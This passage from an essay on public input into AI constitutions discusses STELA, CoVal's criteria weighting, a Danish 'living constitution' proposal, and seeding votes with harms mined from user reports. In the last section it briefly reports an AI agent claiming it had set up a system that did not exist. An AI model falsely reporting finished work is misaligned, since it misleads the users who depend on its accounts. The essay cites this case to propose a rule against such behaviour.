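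For *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions in which four historically underrepresented groups in the United States talked through a language model's answers. Participants could explain a harm to people who shared some of their experience, without first having to persuade everyone else. This makes the method better suited to discovering what a minority considers harmful, although a few small groups can't show how widely others share their views.

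### Scoring models and recording dissent

In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria that participants in its earlier study had rated and written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and some of the criteria contradict each other. The core version has at most four criteria per request, all compatible with one another.

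The core version is tidier but omits some of the disagreement. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version has neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

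The full version's scoring also favours the company's criteria over the public's. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants could rate six ready-made criteria for each request, but nobody else saw the ones they wrote themselves. A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people would count twice as much as an equally well-rated one written by a participant, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

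To test the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. They preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores were better at predicting the group's overall ranking, matching about three-quarters of its comparisons. So far, the researchers have used the criteria to measure models, not to train them. Still, the criteria address a weakness of the 2023 experiment, because anyone can check which ones an answer meets.

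*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, November 2026) proposes keeping disagreements in the constitution itself, using a national AI model for Denmark as its example. A committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing. A disagreement would qualify only if it survived informed discussion, belonged to a recognisable group of people, and concerned values rather than facts.

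A written record of dissent would make capture easier to spot. If the same group's wording was the minority version in every revision, auditors could ask why. The model would still need a way to handle contested provisions, such as presenting both views, using the main wording by default or referring the matter to a person.

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the committee acted in good faith. That condition matters a lot because anyone who wanted to capture such a process would probably target the committee.

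### Who can overrule the public

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule that governs a model's behaviour towards everyone, including people who voted against its principles. Polis softens this problem by requiring support across groups, but does not remove it. The best reply is that any default has this problem. A constitution that a company writes alone also binds users who disagree, without giving them a vote.

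Companies also make the final decisions. Anthropic and its partner chose the seeds, moderated the statements and set the cutoff, while OpenAI chose the requests and reviewed the proposals. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy. Beltoft and colleagues recommend using a "ladder" of citizen participation to state whether the public is advising or deciding. The lowest rungs are exercises staged to approve decisions already made, the middle rungs include non-binding consultation, and the top rungs give citizens real control. By that standard, both experiments were consultations. Consultation is acceptable, and a company may know about dangers that the public doesn't. But a company that wants credit for democratic input should say beforehand which rules the public can change, and explain each refusal afterwards.

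The objection that one country ends up representing many is harder to answer. Huang and colleagues said that other publics would probably write different constitutions. OpenAI included 1,000 people from 19 countries, but that averages about 53 per country, and everyone had to be able to read English. National constitutions like the Danish proposal would help where a country trains its own model, but they would do less for people in smaller or poorer countries who use American or Chinese models.

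### Seeds from mined harms

No published experiment seems to have used harms mined from forums, complaints or reviews as its seed statements. Anthropic's team based some of its seed statements on the company's constitution and made up the rest. OpenAI generated its requests from principles in the Model Spec, and the moral graph began with three requests the researchers chose. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could add their own concerns, and the public constitution includes a principle about scams that was not among the seeds. But people are unlikely to propose a rule against a harm they have never come across.

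Researchers could fill that gap with little effort by turning mined harms into seed statements. For example, one Reddit user's agent reported that it had set up a system that didn't exist. A seed based on this could be "The AI should never say it has finished a task unless it has checked", which voters could accept or reject even if they had never used an agent. Researchers could give half of the participants seeds like this and the other half the seeds a company usually uses, then compare the two constitutions.

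Many of the harms found by mining, though, result from what companies do, such as suddenly withdrawing a companion, wrongly banning accounts or paying drivers unfairly. Participants could vote on rules for these too, but the rules would need a different kind of document, addressed to the company's managers or a regulator, because training a model on them would not change what the company does.
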